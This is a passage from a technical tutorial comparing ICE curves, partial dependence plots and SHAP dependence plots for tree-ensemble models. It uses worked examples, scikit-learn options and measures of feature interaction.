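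Centring at a chosen value works well if the feature has a natural baseline, such as a dose of zero, but the whole curve then depends on one prediction. Suppose the model predicts 2 too much for some rows at the lowest grid value, where there was little training data. Centring there lowers the rest of those rows' curves by 2, so they seem to form a separate group. With mean-centring and 100 grid values, the same error shifts the curves by only 0.02. Mean-centring is also closer to SHAP, which measures from an average. The mean can be taken over the grid or over the feature's values in the data, and the results differ if the grid is evenly spaced and the data are skewed. For comparison with SHAP values, it should be taken over the background data.

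### Marking observed values and colouring by a second feature

Only one point on each ICE curve, the one at the feature's observed value, is a prediction for an actual row of the data. The other points are predictions for rows the analyst created by changing that feature's value, and some may be extrapolations. Goldstein and colleagues therefore put a dot on each curve at the observed value. Predictions deserve little trust in parts of the plot that have many curves but no dots.

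The dots also serve as a check on the grid if the analyst computes each one from the row's actual prediction instead of reading it off the line. If many dots lie clearly above or below their curves, the grid has skipped some steps. On a centred plot, each dot must shift by the same amount as its curve.

Colouring each curve by the row's value of a second feature can show why the curves differ, with one colour per category or a light-to-dark scale for a numeric feature. If curves of different colours go in different directions, the two features probably interact in the model. This works best with centred curves. On an uncentred plot, the second feature's main effect can separate the colours into bands by raising or lowering whole curves without changing their shape. If the centred curves diverge but the colours are mixed, some other feature is responsible. If the colours separate, the cause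 could still be a third feature correlated with the one used for colouring.

### Derivative ICE curves

It is hard to judge by eye whether curves are parallel, so Goldstein and colleagues also plot the curves' slopes. In this derivative ICE plot, the lines coincide if the feature is additive and spread apart if it interacts with other features. A second panel shows the standard deviation of the slopes at each feature value, one of several possible measures of how much the curves differ.

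Tree ensembles are step functions, so estimating the slope of an ICE curve by dividing the difference between neighbouring predictions by the grid spacing gives zeros and spikes. Suppose boosted trees approximate a line with a slope of 5 by taking a step of 0.25 every 0.05 units. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, four out of five calculated slopes are 0 and the fifth is 25. A finer grid makes this worse, because halving the spacing doubles the height of the spikes.

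Goldstein and colleagues therefore smooth each curve before taking its slope. This recovers a slope near 5 in the example, but it also blurs real jumps, such as the jump of 10·x2 when x3 rises past 0 in the function whose slope changes sign. In their boosted model of the simulated data, the slopes for x3 varied between −0.025 and 0.025, and at least some of that range may come from the smoother. A simpler option for trees is to pick two feature values that matter in practice and plot the distribution of the change in prediction between them. This needs no smoothing, and the result is in the units of the outcome.

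### A random forest for Boston house prices

Goldstein and colleagues used all of these plots on the Boston housing dataset. Each row is a census tract, and the outcome is the median home value in thousands of dollars, capped at 50. They fitted a random forest and drew the curves for a feature they describe as the average age of the homes. In the original data, it is the percentage of owner-occupied homes built before 1940.

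The PDP is almost flat, perhaps falling slightly with age, and an analyst who looked only at this line would conclude that the forest makes little use of age. Some of the uncentred ICE curves rise, but the curves are spread over such a wide range of prices that it is hard to tell how many rise or by how much.

When the curves are centred at the lowest age, they show the predicted value rising with age for some tracts and falling for others. The differences reach about 14% of the range of observed prices, or about $6,300 on a range of $5,000 to $50,000. The average curve is flat because the rises and falls cancel out.

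The derivative plot shows where the curves diverge. Below an age of about 60, the slopes are close to zero for every tract. Above 60, some are positive and some negative.

To look for the reason, Goldstein and colleagues coloured the centred curves by whether the tract's average number of rooms was above or below the median. Predicted values tend to rise with age in tracts with larger homes and to fall in tracts with smaller ones. Old, large houses may be desirable and old, small ones not, but the plot can't confirm this, because tracts with large homes also differ in many other ways, including wealth, and the forest may have used any of these. The curves also describe only one fitted forest. Goldstein and colleagues tested whether an interaction like the one they saw in the depression trial could have arisen by chance, but they did not do this for the Boston data.

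### Options in scikit-learn and other software

scikit-learn (2026) released version 1.9.0 on 2 June. The function that draws ICE curves is `PartialDependenceDisplay.from_estimator`, and scikit-learn's *PartialDependenceDisplay* page lists these options:

| Option | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `kind` | `"average"` | `"individual"` draws ICE curves, and `"both"` adds the PDP |
| `centered` | `False` | `True` sets every curve to zero at the first grid value |
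| `grid_resolution` | 100 | number of grid values |
| `percentiles` | (0.05, 0.95) | lowest and highest grid value |
| `custom_values` | none | replaces the grid with the analyst's own values |
| `subsample` | 1,000 | largest number of curves drawn |
| `random_state` | none | a fixed number draws the same rows each time |

With the default percentiles, `centered=True` centres the curves at the 5th percentile, not the minimum. The function has no option for mean-centring, slopes, dots or colouring by a second feature. For these, the analyst can get the numbers from `partial_dependence` with `kind="individual"` and plot them separately. The function also uses the same vertical scale for all one-feature plots in a figure, so a weak feature can look flat next to a strong one.

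For regression models, the curves show the output of `predict`. For a boosted model of counts with a log link, `predict` returns the expected count, while the SHAP values are on the log scale. The analyst should take the logarithm of the predictions before centring or averaging the curves, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms.

By default, scikit-learn computes the PDP for its own forests and boosted trees with Friedman's shortcut, which it calls `method="recursion"`. The slower method, `"brute"`, needs a full pass over the data for each grid value, as scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* explains. The shortcut produces only the average, so scikit-learn switches to the slower method whenever an analyst requests ICE curves. This switch can also change the PDP, for example from 8 to 5 for x1 above 0 in the four-cell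 tree with x1 at the root. An analyst can set `method="brute"` to make the PDP the average of the ICE curves in every plot.

The shortcut has two other faults. For `GradientBoostingRegressor`, it leaves out the model's starting prediction, which normally shifts the whole PDP by a constant. It also gave wrong values for categorical features in several tree models, including the newer `HistGradientBoostingRegressor`. The next release, still in development in November 2026, uses the slower method for such features, according to scikit-learn's changelog *Version 1.10* (2026). It also slightly changes the percentile calculation, so grids may shift a little after an upgrade.

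In R, Goldstein and colleagues' package, ICEbox, draws centred and derivative curves and can cluster similar curves. The packages pdp and iml also draw ICE curves. For boosted models from the gbm package, pdp computes partial dependence with Friedman's shortcut by default, as *Partial Dependence Trees* notes, so the PDP can again differ from the average of the ICE curves.

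## Reading the two plots of one feature side by side

A SHAP dependence plot and an ICE plot of the same feature have the same horizontal axis, and both vertical axes are in units of the prediction, but the plots often disagree. The ICE curves may be twice as steep as the SHAP plot, or a row may have a clearly positive SHAP value and a flat ICE curve. If the SHAP values are interventional and both plots use the same background data, these differences come from interactions. An ICE curve includes every interaction in full, a SHAP value includes only a share of each, and the PDP leaves them out.

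### One decomposition behind the three plots

A model is the sum of a constant, main effects and interactions, but the size of each term depends on a convention. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, use a convention that suits all three plots. They build the terms from v(S), the average prediction when the row's values for the features in S are known and the background data fill in the rest:

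g₀ = v(∅)

g₁ = v({1}) − g₀

g₁₂ = v({1,2}) − g₁ − g₂ − g₀

Each larger interaction term is likewise the part of v that the smaller terms don't account for. When every feature is known, v is the row's own prediction, so all the terms add up to that prediction. If a feature is additive in the model, every interaction term that contains it is zero under this convention.

For feature j and a given row, the three plots then show these quantities:

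| Quantity | Terms it contains |
|---|---|
| PDP at the row's value, minus the average prediction | g_j |
| SHAP value | g_j + ½ · Σ g_jk + ⅓ · Σ g_jkl + … |
| ICE curve at the row's value, minus the curve's mean | g_j + Σ g_jk + Σ g_jkl + … |

The sums run over all interactions that include feature j, and the curve's mean is taken over the feature's values in the background data.

The PDP line of the table is the definition of g_j, because the height of the PDP at the row's value is v({j}). The height of the ICE curve at the row's own value is the prediction, which contains every term. The curve's mean is the average prediction when every feature except j is known, which contains every term without j. Subtracting the mean therefore leaves all the terms with j. Herbinger and colleagues prove that this holds for the whole mean-centred curve, not only at the observed value. Laberge and colleagues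 arrive at the same quantity from permutation feature importance, which replaces a feature's values with noise and measures how much the model's output worsens.

The fractions in the SHAP value come from the orders in which features become known. An interaction of k features affects the average prediction only once all k are known, so in any one order its whole amount goes to the feature that comes last. Each of the k features comes last in 1/k of the orders. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, work through the case of three features:

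φ₁ = ⅓ · g₁ + ⅙ · (g₁ + g₁₂) + ⅙ · (g₁ + g₁₃) + ⅓ · (g₁ + g₁₂ + g₁₃ + g₁₂₃)

φ₁ = g₁ + ½ · (g₁₂ + g₁₃) + ⅓ · g₁₂₃

Herren and colleagues note that this equal division always holds, but the terms are functional ANOVA effects only if the averages treat the features as independent. When features are correlated, the variances of the terms no longer add up to the variance of the predictions. *InstaSHAP* (2025) adds that an interaction term can then reflect both a joint effect of the features and information they share.

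If a feature takes part only in pairwise interactions, its SHAP value lies exactly halfway between the other two quantities. This is true of every model with two features. It is also true of boosted trees with a depth of at most 2, because no path in such a tree tests more than two features. An analyst who has the SHAP value and the PDP can then work out the third quantity:

centred ICE height = 2 · SHAP value − centred PDP height

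For shallow ensembles, every term can also be computed. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) rewrites these ensembles as main effects and interactions, then adds up each feature's shares of those terms to get exact Shapley values.

The halfway rule fails when three or more features interact, and the SHAP value can then fall outside the range between the centred PDP and the centred ICE curve. Suppose a feature's main effect is 0 in some row, its pairwise interactions add up to +6 and a three-way interaction contributes −6. The centred PDP and the centred ICE curve are both at 0, but the SHAP value is 6/2 − 6/3 = +1.

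### A function whose slope changes sign

The function from the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues shows how far apart the plots can be:

f(x) = 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 + 10·x2·1(x3 ≥ 0)

Again, the features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the average prediction is 0. The rising and falling ICE curves of x2 cancel out, so its PDP is flat. The PDP of x3 is also flat, because the jump at x3 = 0 is 10·x2 and x2 averages 0. Neither feature has a main effect, so they affect the prediction only through their interaction, which is −5·x2 when x3 is below 0 and +5·x2 otherwise. Each feature's SHAP value is half of that interaction.

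| Slope in x2 | Rows with x3 below 0 | Rows with x3 at or above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| PDP | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP dependence plot | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| ICE curves | −5 | +5 |

An analyst who reads the slope of the SHAP plot as the effect of changing x2 will therefore report half the true effect. For example, a row with x1 = 0, x2 = 0.8 and x3 = 0.5 has a prediction of 4, and x2 and x3 each have a SHAP value of 2. If x2 drops to −0.8, the prediction falls by 8, from 4 to −4, but the SHAP value of x2 falls by only 4, from 2 to −2. The rest of the drop is in the SHAP value of x3, which also falls from 2 to −2 even though x3 has not changed.

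*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) explains a similar disagreement in a medical model, where a SHAP dependence plot for age differs strongly from a curve of one patient's prediction as age varies. The prediction is the sum of all the SHAP values, so the plot would match the curve if the other features' SHAP values stayed the same when age changed, but in a model with interactions they generally change too.

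Doubling the SHAP slope gives the ICE slope here only because x2 has no main effect. With pairwise interactions, the SHAP slope for a row is the average of the PDP's slope and the slope of that row's ICE curve, so the SHAP plot shows the main effect at full size but halves the differences between rows. For a product of three such features, x1·x2·x3, the SHAP slope would be a third of the ICE slope.

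A SHAP value near zero can also mislead. At x2 = 0, every row has a SHAP value of zero for x2, yet every ICE curve is as steep there as anywhere else, and raising x2 to 0.2 changes the prediction by 1, up or down. The SHAP values would be zero even if SHAP did not divide the interaction between the features, because each ICE curve passes through its own mean at x2 = 0. A SHAP value of zero means that the feature's current value does not move the prediction away from the average, but the prediction may still be very sensitive to changes in the feature.

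The SHAP plot of x3 is harder to read than that of x2. At every value of x3, the points spread evenly between −2.5 and 2.5, and the band looks the same on both sides of 0. Without colour, the plot could pass for noise. The ICE curves of x3 show a clear jump at 0, and its size ranges from −10 to +10 depending on the row's value of x2.

The feature rankings also differ. The average absolute SHAP value is 1.25 for both x2 and x3 and 0.1 for x1. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, instead take the standard deviation of the predictions along each ICE curve and average it over the curves. By this measure, x2 scores about 2.9 and x3 about 2.5, so they are no longer tied. The corresponding scores from the PDPs are 0.01 or less for x2 and x3 but 0.12 for x1, which ranks the least important feature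 first. Palar and colleagues also measure how much the scores vary between curves, and they find no variation for x2. The x2 curves slope in opposite directions but are equally steep, so an analyst who relied on this measure of variation would miss the interaction.

Laberge and colleagues give an example in which one feature, x1, acts purely as a switch. The model predicts x0 if x1 is at least 0 and x2 otherwise, and the features are again independent and between −1 and 1. The PDP of x1 is flat. For a row with x1 at least 0, the mean-centred ICE curve has a height of (x0 − x2)/2 at the row's own value, and the SHAP value is (x0 − x2)/4. If importance is the average squared value, x1 scores 0 on the PDP, about 0.04 on SHAP and about 0.17 on the ICE-based measure. All three scores describe the same model, so readers need to know how each measure treats interactions to interpret its score.

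### Flat curves with non-zero SHAP values

In the four-cell tree, SHAP can show an effect where the ICE curve shows none. The tree predicts 10 if x1 and x2 are both above 0 and otherwise 0, and its average prediction is 4. With the 100 training rows as background data, the three quantities for x1 are:

| Row | Number of rows | Centred PDP | SHAP value | Centred ICE curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both above 0 | 40 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
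| only x1 above 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| only x2 above 0 | 10 | −4 | −4.5 | −5 |
| neither above 0 | 40 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The tree has only two features, so the SHAP value is the midpoint in every line.

For the ten rows where only x1 is above 0, the ICE curve for x1 is flat because the prediction is 0 whatever x1 is. The SHAP value for x1 is still +0.5, the average of its contributions in the two possible orders. If x1 becomes known first, the average prediction rises from 4 to 5, a contribution of 1. If x2 becomes known first, the average prediction is already 0 and x1 adds nothing. (The path-dependent value would be 2 if the tree split on x1 first.) An analyst who took the positive SHAP value to mean that a lower x1 would reduce the prediction would be wrong for all ten rows. The curves are also flat for the 40 rows with neither feature above 0, so half of all rows have a flat ICE curve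 for x1 but a nonzero SHAP value.

Some researchers regard such values as errors. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a regression model whose SHAP values it calls misleading. It judges them by logical explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose values are enough to determine the prediction. In the ten rows where only x1 is above 0, the value of x2 alone determines that the prediction is 0, so x1 belongs to no such set and by this standard should get no credit. But +0.5 correctly describes how much the average prediction changes when x1 becomes known, averaged over cases where x2 is known and cases where it isn't. The mistake is using this value to predict what would happen if x1 changed in a row while x2 stayed the same.

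The ICE curves also fail to show that, in this tree, raising both features together adds 10 to the prediction for the 40 rows with neither feature above 0. Each curve changes only one feature, so the curves for these rows are flat, and someone who looked only at them might conclude that nothing could raise the prediction. The SHAP values of −2 for each feature do at least indicate that both values go with a below-average prediction.

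### When the plots agree

If a boosted trees model is additive in a feature, meaning the feature doesn't interact with any others, the feature's SHAP dependence plot has the same shape as its PDP and each of its ICE curves, apart from a vertical shift. Mayer (2022) proves this for both path-dependent and interventional SHAP in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*.

The proof deals with the trees one at a time:

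1. If a tree never splits on the feature, it gives the feature a SHAP value of zero, and its partial dependence curve is flat.
2. If a tree splits only on that feature, it is a function of one variable. The SHAP values must add up to the prediction minus a constant, and only one feature can receive any credit, so its SHAP value equals the prediction minus that constant.
3. Both SHAP values and partial dependence add up over trees, so the two curves for the whole model differ only by a constant.

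For such a feature, an analyst can read the SHAP plot as the effect of changing the feature while the other features stay fixed. Two rows with the same value of the feature have the same SHAP value, so the points form a single line.

Mayer illustrates the result with 82,017 synthetic insurance claims for injuries at work. Two XGBoost models with a log link predict the final cost of a claim from ten features, such as the insurer's initial estimate, the worker's age and weekly pay, and the date of the accident. Mayer draws the plots on the log scale for 1,000 rows.

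Each tree in the first model has a single split, so no features can interact and the SHAP dependence plots run parallel to the PDPs. The plot for sex, for example, shows that being female raises the predicted log cost by 0.32, and so the predicted cost by about 38%, with everything else unchanged.

Mayer's other model has trees of depth 2 and an interaction constraint that keeps the accident date and sex from combining with other features. The plots for these two features are still exactly parallel to the PDPs, while the SHAP plots of the other features show vertical scatter. An analyst who wants one feature's effect to be easy to read can therefore constrain only that feature and let the others interact.

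The proof assumes that no tree combines the feature with any other, which is a stronger condition than the predictions being additive. Suppose a model consists of the four-cell tree with x1 at the root and a tree with x2 at the root whose predictions are the negatives of the first tree's. The two cancel, so the model predicts 0 for every row and all its PDPs and ICE curves are flat. The path-dependent SHAP values for a row with both features above 0 are 4.5 − 1.5 = +3 for x1 and 1.5 − 4.5 = −3 for x2. The interventional values are both 0. Real ensembles are unlikely to cancel exactly, but this is another reason to use interventional SHAP when comparing the plots.

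### The Friedman function

Most fitted models fall between the additive case and the function whose slope changes sign. Palar and colleagues compare the plots on a common test function named after Friedman:

f(x) = 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 − 5·x5

In Palar and colleagues' example, each feature lies between 0 and 1, and only x1 and x2 interact. The ICE curves for x1 are almost flat when x2 is small, but rise and then fall when x2 is large. When Palar and colleagues colour the curves by x2, the colours change in order from the flat curves to the strongly curved ones. When they colour by x4 instead, the colours are mixed, as expected for a feature that doesn't interact with x1.

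The SHAP dependence plot for x1 also reveals the interaction, but Palar and colleagues note that it does not make the flat region obvious. Their explanation is that SHAP values are meant to describe contributions to individual predictions, not the effect of changing an input. The halfway rule gives a more exact reason. The table shows the values for independent, evenly spread features. For the ICE curves and the PDP, it includes only the sine term, because the other terms just move the curves up or down.

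| | x1 = 0 | x1 = 0.5 | x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curve, x2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ICE curve, x2 = 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| PDP | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SHAP value, x2 = 0 | −2.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| SHAP value, x2 = 1 | −5.8 | 2.4 | −2.6 |

When x2 is 0, x1 has no effect on the prediction, but the SHAP values of these rows still rise by 3.2 between x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5, half the rise of the PDP. The SHAP plot has no flat line of points to match the flat ICE curves. When x2 is 1, the prediction falls by 10 between x1 = 0.5 and x1 = 1, but the SHAP value falls by only 5 because the PDP has the same height at both values of x1. The SHAP plot thus makes the effect of x1 look more similar across rows than it is.

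Palar and colleagues see a similar contrast in a polynomial model that predicts the load on a wind turbine's tower from five wind and wave features. They reached similar conclusions from both kinds of plot, but found the SHAP plots more disordered and the effect of changing a feature easier to see in the smooth ICE curves. This advantage would be smaller for a tree ensemble, because its ICE curves have steps.

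### Inferring a model's behaviour from SHAP values

These examples might be unusual functions that analysts rarely meet. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what can be concluded in general about a model's behaviour from a single row's attributions, the credit that a method such as SHAP gives to each feature. Suppose a user has only the row's SHAP values and wants to decide whether the prediction rises or falls as a feature increases slightly from its current value. Any decision rule has one success rate for recognising a rising model and another for recognising a falling one. The paper proves that these two rates, each taken in the worst case over all models of that kind, cannot add up to more than 1, the total that a coin toss achieves.

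The theorem covers every method with two properties. The attributions must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and in an additive model each feature's attribution must be the one it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. The theorem also needs two conditions:

- Some of the background data must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
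- The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the row and are piecewise linear elsewhere.

The proof relies on the fact that a SHAP value depends on predictions far from the row. Take a model with a single feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a row at x = 0. The model predicts 5 when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and c elsewhere. The average prediction is 2.5 + c/2, so the SHAP value at x = 0 is 2.5 − c/2. It is 2.5 if c is 0, zero if c is 5 and −5 if c is 15, although the curve around the row is flat in all three cases. The SHAP value also stays the same if the flat stretch is replaced by a rising or falling staircase that has a height of 5 at x = 0 and an average of 5. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model exists for any combination of local behaviour and attribution.

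This example has no interactions, so disagreement between SHAP and ICE plots is not the only problem. But the theorem is about the SHAP values of one row. In the one-feature model, a dependence plot with many rows would reproduce the model's curve exactly, as in Mayer's result. An analyst can therefore see which way the prediction goes from the whole plot of an additive feature, but not from one row's SHAP values alone.

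Misreadings of this kind occur in published research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, which measures how the treatment affects survival. In the function whose slope changes sign, the same reasoning would lead a reader to conclude that x2 is irrelevant for every row with x2 near 0.

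Models trained on real data may behave better than the worst case because, as Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge, the training data or the learning algorithm might supply helpful structure. They offer two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived models. One is a calculation for curves of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. Under their assumptions about the background data, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the direction of the curve in at least a quarter of cases.

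The other is a set of experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and computed attributions for 20 rows. They then used the SHAP values to infer whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked these inferences by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range and recomputing the prediction. SHAP did little better than random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the row sometimes did much better.

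It is less clear how much of this applies to tree ensembles. The theorem requires continuous piecewise-linear functions, so as stated it does not cover tree ensembles, which are step functions. None of the experiments used trees either. However, the one-feature example needs only a few splits, so the mechanism does work for trees. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines whether knowing an explanation narrows down the functions that the model could be. For SHAP, this depends on how rich the class of functions is. SHAP explanations are not informative for the class of all decision trees, but they can be for a restricted class. If the analyst knows that a model is additive, for instance, the SHAP plot shows each feature's effect completely.

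*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends these methods more generally. It argues against "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use a method until researchers have settled exactly what it measures, and accepts such criticisms mainly as guidance for research. For SHAP values of tree ensembles, this defence is reasonable as long as the analyst uses them to divide up a prediction. It does not justify using a SHAP value to forecast the effect of a change, for which a direct method exists.

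Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and computing the new prediction, which for one feature amounts to drawing an ICE curve. They prove that repeated predictions can detect sensitivity to a feature as reliably as the user wants, provided that the model's output cannot change faster than some known rate. Tree ensembles do not meet that condition because their predictions jump, but a grid based on their thresholds gives the exact curve. The number of predictions needed grows quickly when several features change together. In an example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 predictions to detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time.

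### Drawing the plots on one pair of axes

The three quantities are easiest to compare in a single figure. To make their heights comparable, the analyst can follow these steps:

1. Choose one set of background rows and use it for the SHAP values, the PDP and the means of the ICE curves. If the SHAP package draws its own sample of 100 rows, the heights will not match exactly.
2. Compute interventional SHAP values, and compute the curves on the same output scale.
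3. Subtract the average prediction from the PDP.
4. Subtract from each ICE curve its mean over the feature's values in the background data.
5. Plot the PDP as a line, the SHAP values as points and the ICE curves as thin lines, with a dot on each curve at the row's observed value.

Step 3 matters when features are correlated, because the mean of the PDP can then differ from the average prediction. In the four-cell tree, the PDP of x1 has a mean of 2.5 over the training rows, while the average prediction is 4. Subtracting 2.5 instead of 4 would place the PDP 1.5 too high, and the halfway rule would not work.

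Each row now has three heights at its observed value: the PDP line, the SHAP point and the dot on the ICE curve. If they coincide for all rows, the feature is additive as far as these rows show. Laberge and colleagues prove that any two of these heights can differ only if the model contains an interaction. If the SHAP point is halfway between the line and the dot, the pattern fits pairwise interactions. If it is clearly not halfway, three or more features interact.

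The heights at one value do not show how the prediction changes, so the analyst should also look at the shape of the ICE curve around the dot. When a row of the function whose slope changes sign has x2 = 0, all three heights are zero, and only the curve shows that the prediction is sensitive to x2. The figure also does not show which features interact with the plotted one. Identifying them requires colouring or a separate measure of interaction.

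The table sets out what an analyst can and cannot read from each plot.

| Plot | Share of each interaction | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | none | the average change in the prediction when the feature changes | effects that differ between rows, including opposite effects that cancel out |
| ICE curves | all of it | the change in each row's prediction when only this feature changes | changes that need two or more features to move together, and how much of a prediction to credit to the feature |
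| SHAP dependence plot | an equal share for each feature involved | how far the feature's actual value moves each row's prediction from the average, with vertical spread where features interact | the full size of effects that depend on other features, and flat curves of individual rows |
| SHAP value of a single row | an equal share for each feature involved | the feature's part in that prediction | whether the prediction would rise, fall or stay the same if the feature changed |

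## Finding which features interact

If a row's SHAP point lies off the PDP, the plotted feature interacts with another feature, but the plot doesn't show which one. An analyst can first check whether the feature interacts, then measure how strongly, identify the other feature, and test whether the interaction is in the data or only in the fitted model.

The analyst has to choose the output scale before looking for interactions, because an interaction on one scale can disappear on another. Suppose a boosted model with a log link is additive in a feature, and raising the feature adds 0.7 to the raw output. The ICE curves are parallel on the log scale, but on the original scale the same change roughly doubles every prediction, from 10 to 20 in one row and from 100 to 200 in another, so the curves are not parallel.

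### Checking whether a feature interacts

An interaction shows up as vertical spread in a dependence plot of interventional SHAP values, and as mean-centred ICE curves that don't coincide. ICE curves are the more sensitive check, because a SHAP value includes only a share of each interaction. The analyst should check both plots over the feature's whole range, because the differences can disappear at a single value, as they do at x2 = 0 in the function whose slope changes sign.

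Almost no tree ensemble passes this check perfectly, because a tree that splits on one feature and then on another usually creates at least a small interaction between them, even if the true relationship is additive. It is therefore more useful to compare the size of the spread with the feature's overall effect.

Neither plot shows which other features interact with the plotted one. The gap between a row's centred ICE curve and the PDP is the sum of all the feature's interactions in that row, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes. A gap of +3 could be a single interaction of +3 with age, or +5 with age and −2 with income. Colouring the points or curves by another feature can identify the interaction if one feature dominates, but Herbinger and colleagues point out that the colours rarely form a clear pattern when the model contains complex interactions. The analyst also has to try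 every candidate, which means 29 coloured plots per feature for a model with 30 features.

### Measuring the strength of interactions

Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed the H-statistic in 2008. It measures how much of the variation in a model's predictions comes from interactions between feature j and all the others. As Herbinger and colleagues give it, the formula is

H_j² = Σ [f(x) − PD_j(x_j) − PD_−j(x_−j)]² / Σ f(x)²

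The sums run over the rows, and each of the three functions is first centred by subtracting its mean. PD_j is the ordinary partial dependence curve. PD_−j keeps a row's other features and averages the prediction over the values of feature j, so it is the mean of that row's ICE curve. When features are independent, the term in square brackets is therefore the gap between the dot on the row's centred ICE curve and the centred PDP. If feature j's effect is additive, every gap is zero, and so is H_j.

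In the function whose slope changes sign, H² is 0 for x1 and 0.998 for both x2 and x3. For the four-cell tree, the bracket is +1 in the 80 rows with both features or neither above 0 and −4 in the other 20. This gives

H² = (80 · 1 + 20 · 16) / (40 · 36 + 60 · 16) = 400 / 2,400 ≈ 0.17

If the 100 rows were spread evenly over the four cells, H² would be 0.33 for the same tree. H² therefore depends on both the model and the data, so a difference in H² between datasets may not reflect a difference between the models.

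The calculation combines each row's value of the feature with every row's values of the other features, so 1,000 rows require a million predictions per feature. Many of those combinations may be unrealistic, so the H-statistic has the same extrapolation problem as the PDP. Herbinger and colleagues note that nobody has established which values count as high or low. In one of their simulations, even a feature that didn't influence the outcome and wasn't correlated with the other features had H-statistics above 0. An analyst can use the statistic to rank features, but a positive value alone is not evidence of an interaction in the data.

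Palar and colleagues start from the ICE curves instead. Their mean ICE importance is the standard deviation along each curve, averaged over the rows, and the spread measures how much that standard deviation varies between rows. They compute the importance of the PDP in the same way. Their results for the function whose slope changes sign and for the Friedman function, in which only x1 and x2 interact, include these values:

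| Function | Feature | PDP importance | Mean ICE importance | Spread of ICE importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slope changes sign | x1 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0 |
| slope changes sign | x2 | 0.003 | 2.908 | 0 |
| slope changes sign | x3 | 0.010 | 2.505 | 1.449 |
| Friedman | x1 | 2.176 | 2.415 | 0.856 |
| Friedman | x4 | 2.908 | 2.908 | 0 |

The spread is 0 for x2, as it is for the additive feature x1, because the curves of x2 differ in direction but not in steepness. Palar and colleagues acknowledge that the spread misses this kind of interaction and advise looking at the curves.

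The mean ICE importance, 2.908, is far above the PDP importance, 0.003, so comparing them also exposes this case. Palar and colleagues suggest that the two are equal if there is no interaction and that the ICE importance is higher if there is one. But they can also be equal when features interact. In the function x1·x2, with both features between 0 and 1, the ICE curves of x1 all rise, at slopes between 0 and 1. Both importances are 0.144, because curves that differ only in steepness don't cancel out when averaged. The spread, 0.083, does reveal the interaction. Each check can detect interactions that the other misses, and if the importances are equal and the spread is also 0, all the centred curves must be identical.

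These measures don't show which other feature a feature interacts with either. In the wind-turbine model, wind speed was the most important feature, but the spread was larger for wind direction and wave height. Palar and colleagues had to compute separate measures for each pair of features to find out which ones interacted. All of these pairwise measures ranked the interaction between wind direction and wave height as the strongest.

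### Naming the partner with SHAP interaction values

A SHAP interaction value is the part of a row's prediction credited to a pair of features jointly. Lundberg and colleagues took the idea from the Shapley interaction index, which game theorists had developed for pairs and larger groups of players. In the notation used earlier for SHAP values, the interaction value of features j and k is

Φ_jk = ½ · Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {j,k}) − v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S ∪ {k}) + v(S)]

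w(S) = |S|! · (p − |S| − 2)! / (p − 1)!

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out both j and k. The square bracket is the change in the average prediction when both features become known, minus the changes that each would cause alone. The factor ½ divides the result equally between the two features, so Φ_jk and Φ_kj are the same. Whatever remains of a feature's SHAP value is its main part:

Φ_jj = φ_j − Σ Φ_jk

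Each SHAP value is thus the sum of one main part and p − 1 pair parts. For x1 in the four-cell tree, the interventional values are:

| Row | SHAP value of x1 | Main part | Pair part with x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both above 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| only x1 above 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| only x2 above 0 | −4.5 | −4 | −0.5 |
| neither above 0 | −2 | −4 | 2 |

The main part depends only on x1 and equals the height of the centred PDP. All the vertical spread comes from the pair part. The ICE curves are flat for rows with neither feature above 0 because the whole interaction, which is twice the pair part, is +4 and cancels the main effect of −4.

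The main part isn't always a pure main effect. If three features j, k and l interact, the formulas above assign the terms of the decomposition as follows:

Φ_jk = ½ · g_jk + ¼ · g_jkl

Φ_jj = g_j − ⅙ · g_jkl

The pair parts take more of the three-way interaction than the SHAP value contains, so the main part takes a negative share to make up the difference. An analyst can therefore check for such interactions by plotting the main parts against the feature's values. Three or more features interact if the points scatter, while a single line means the interactions are probably all pairwise.

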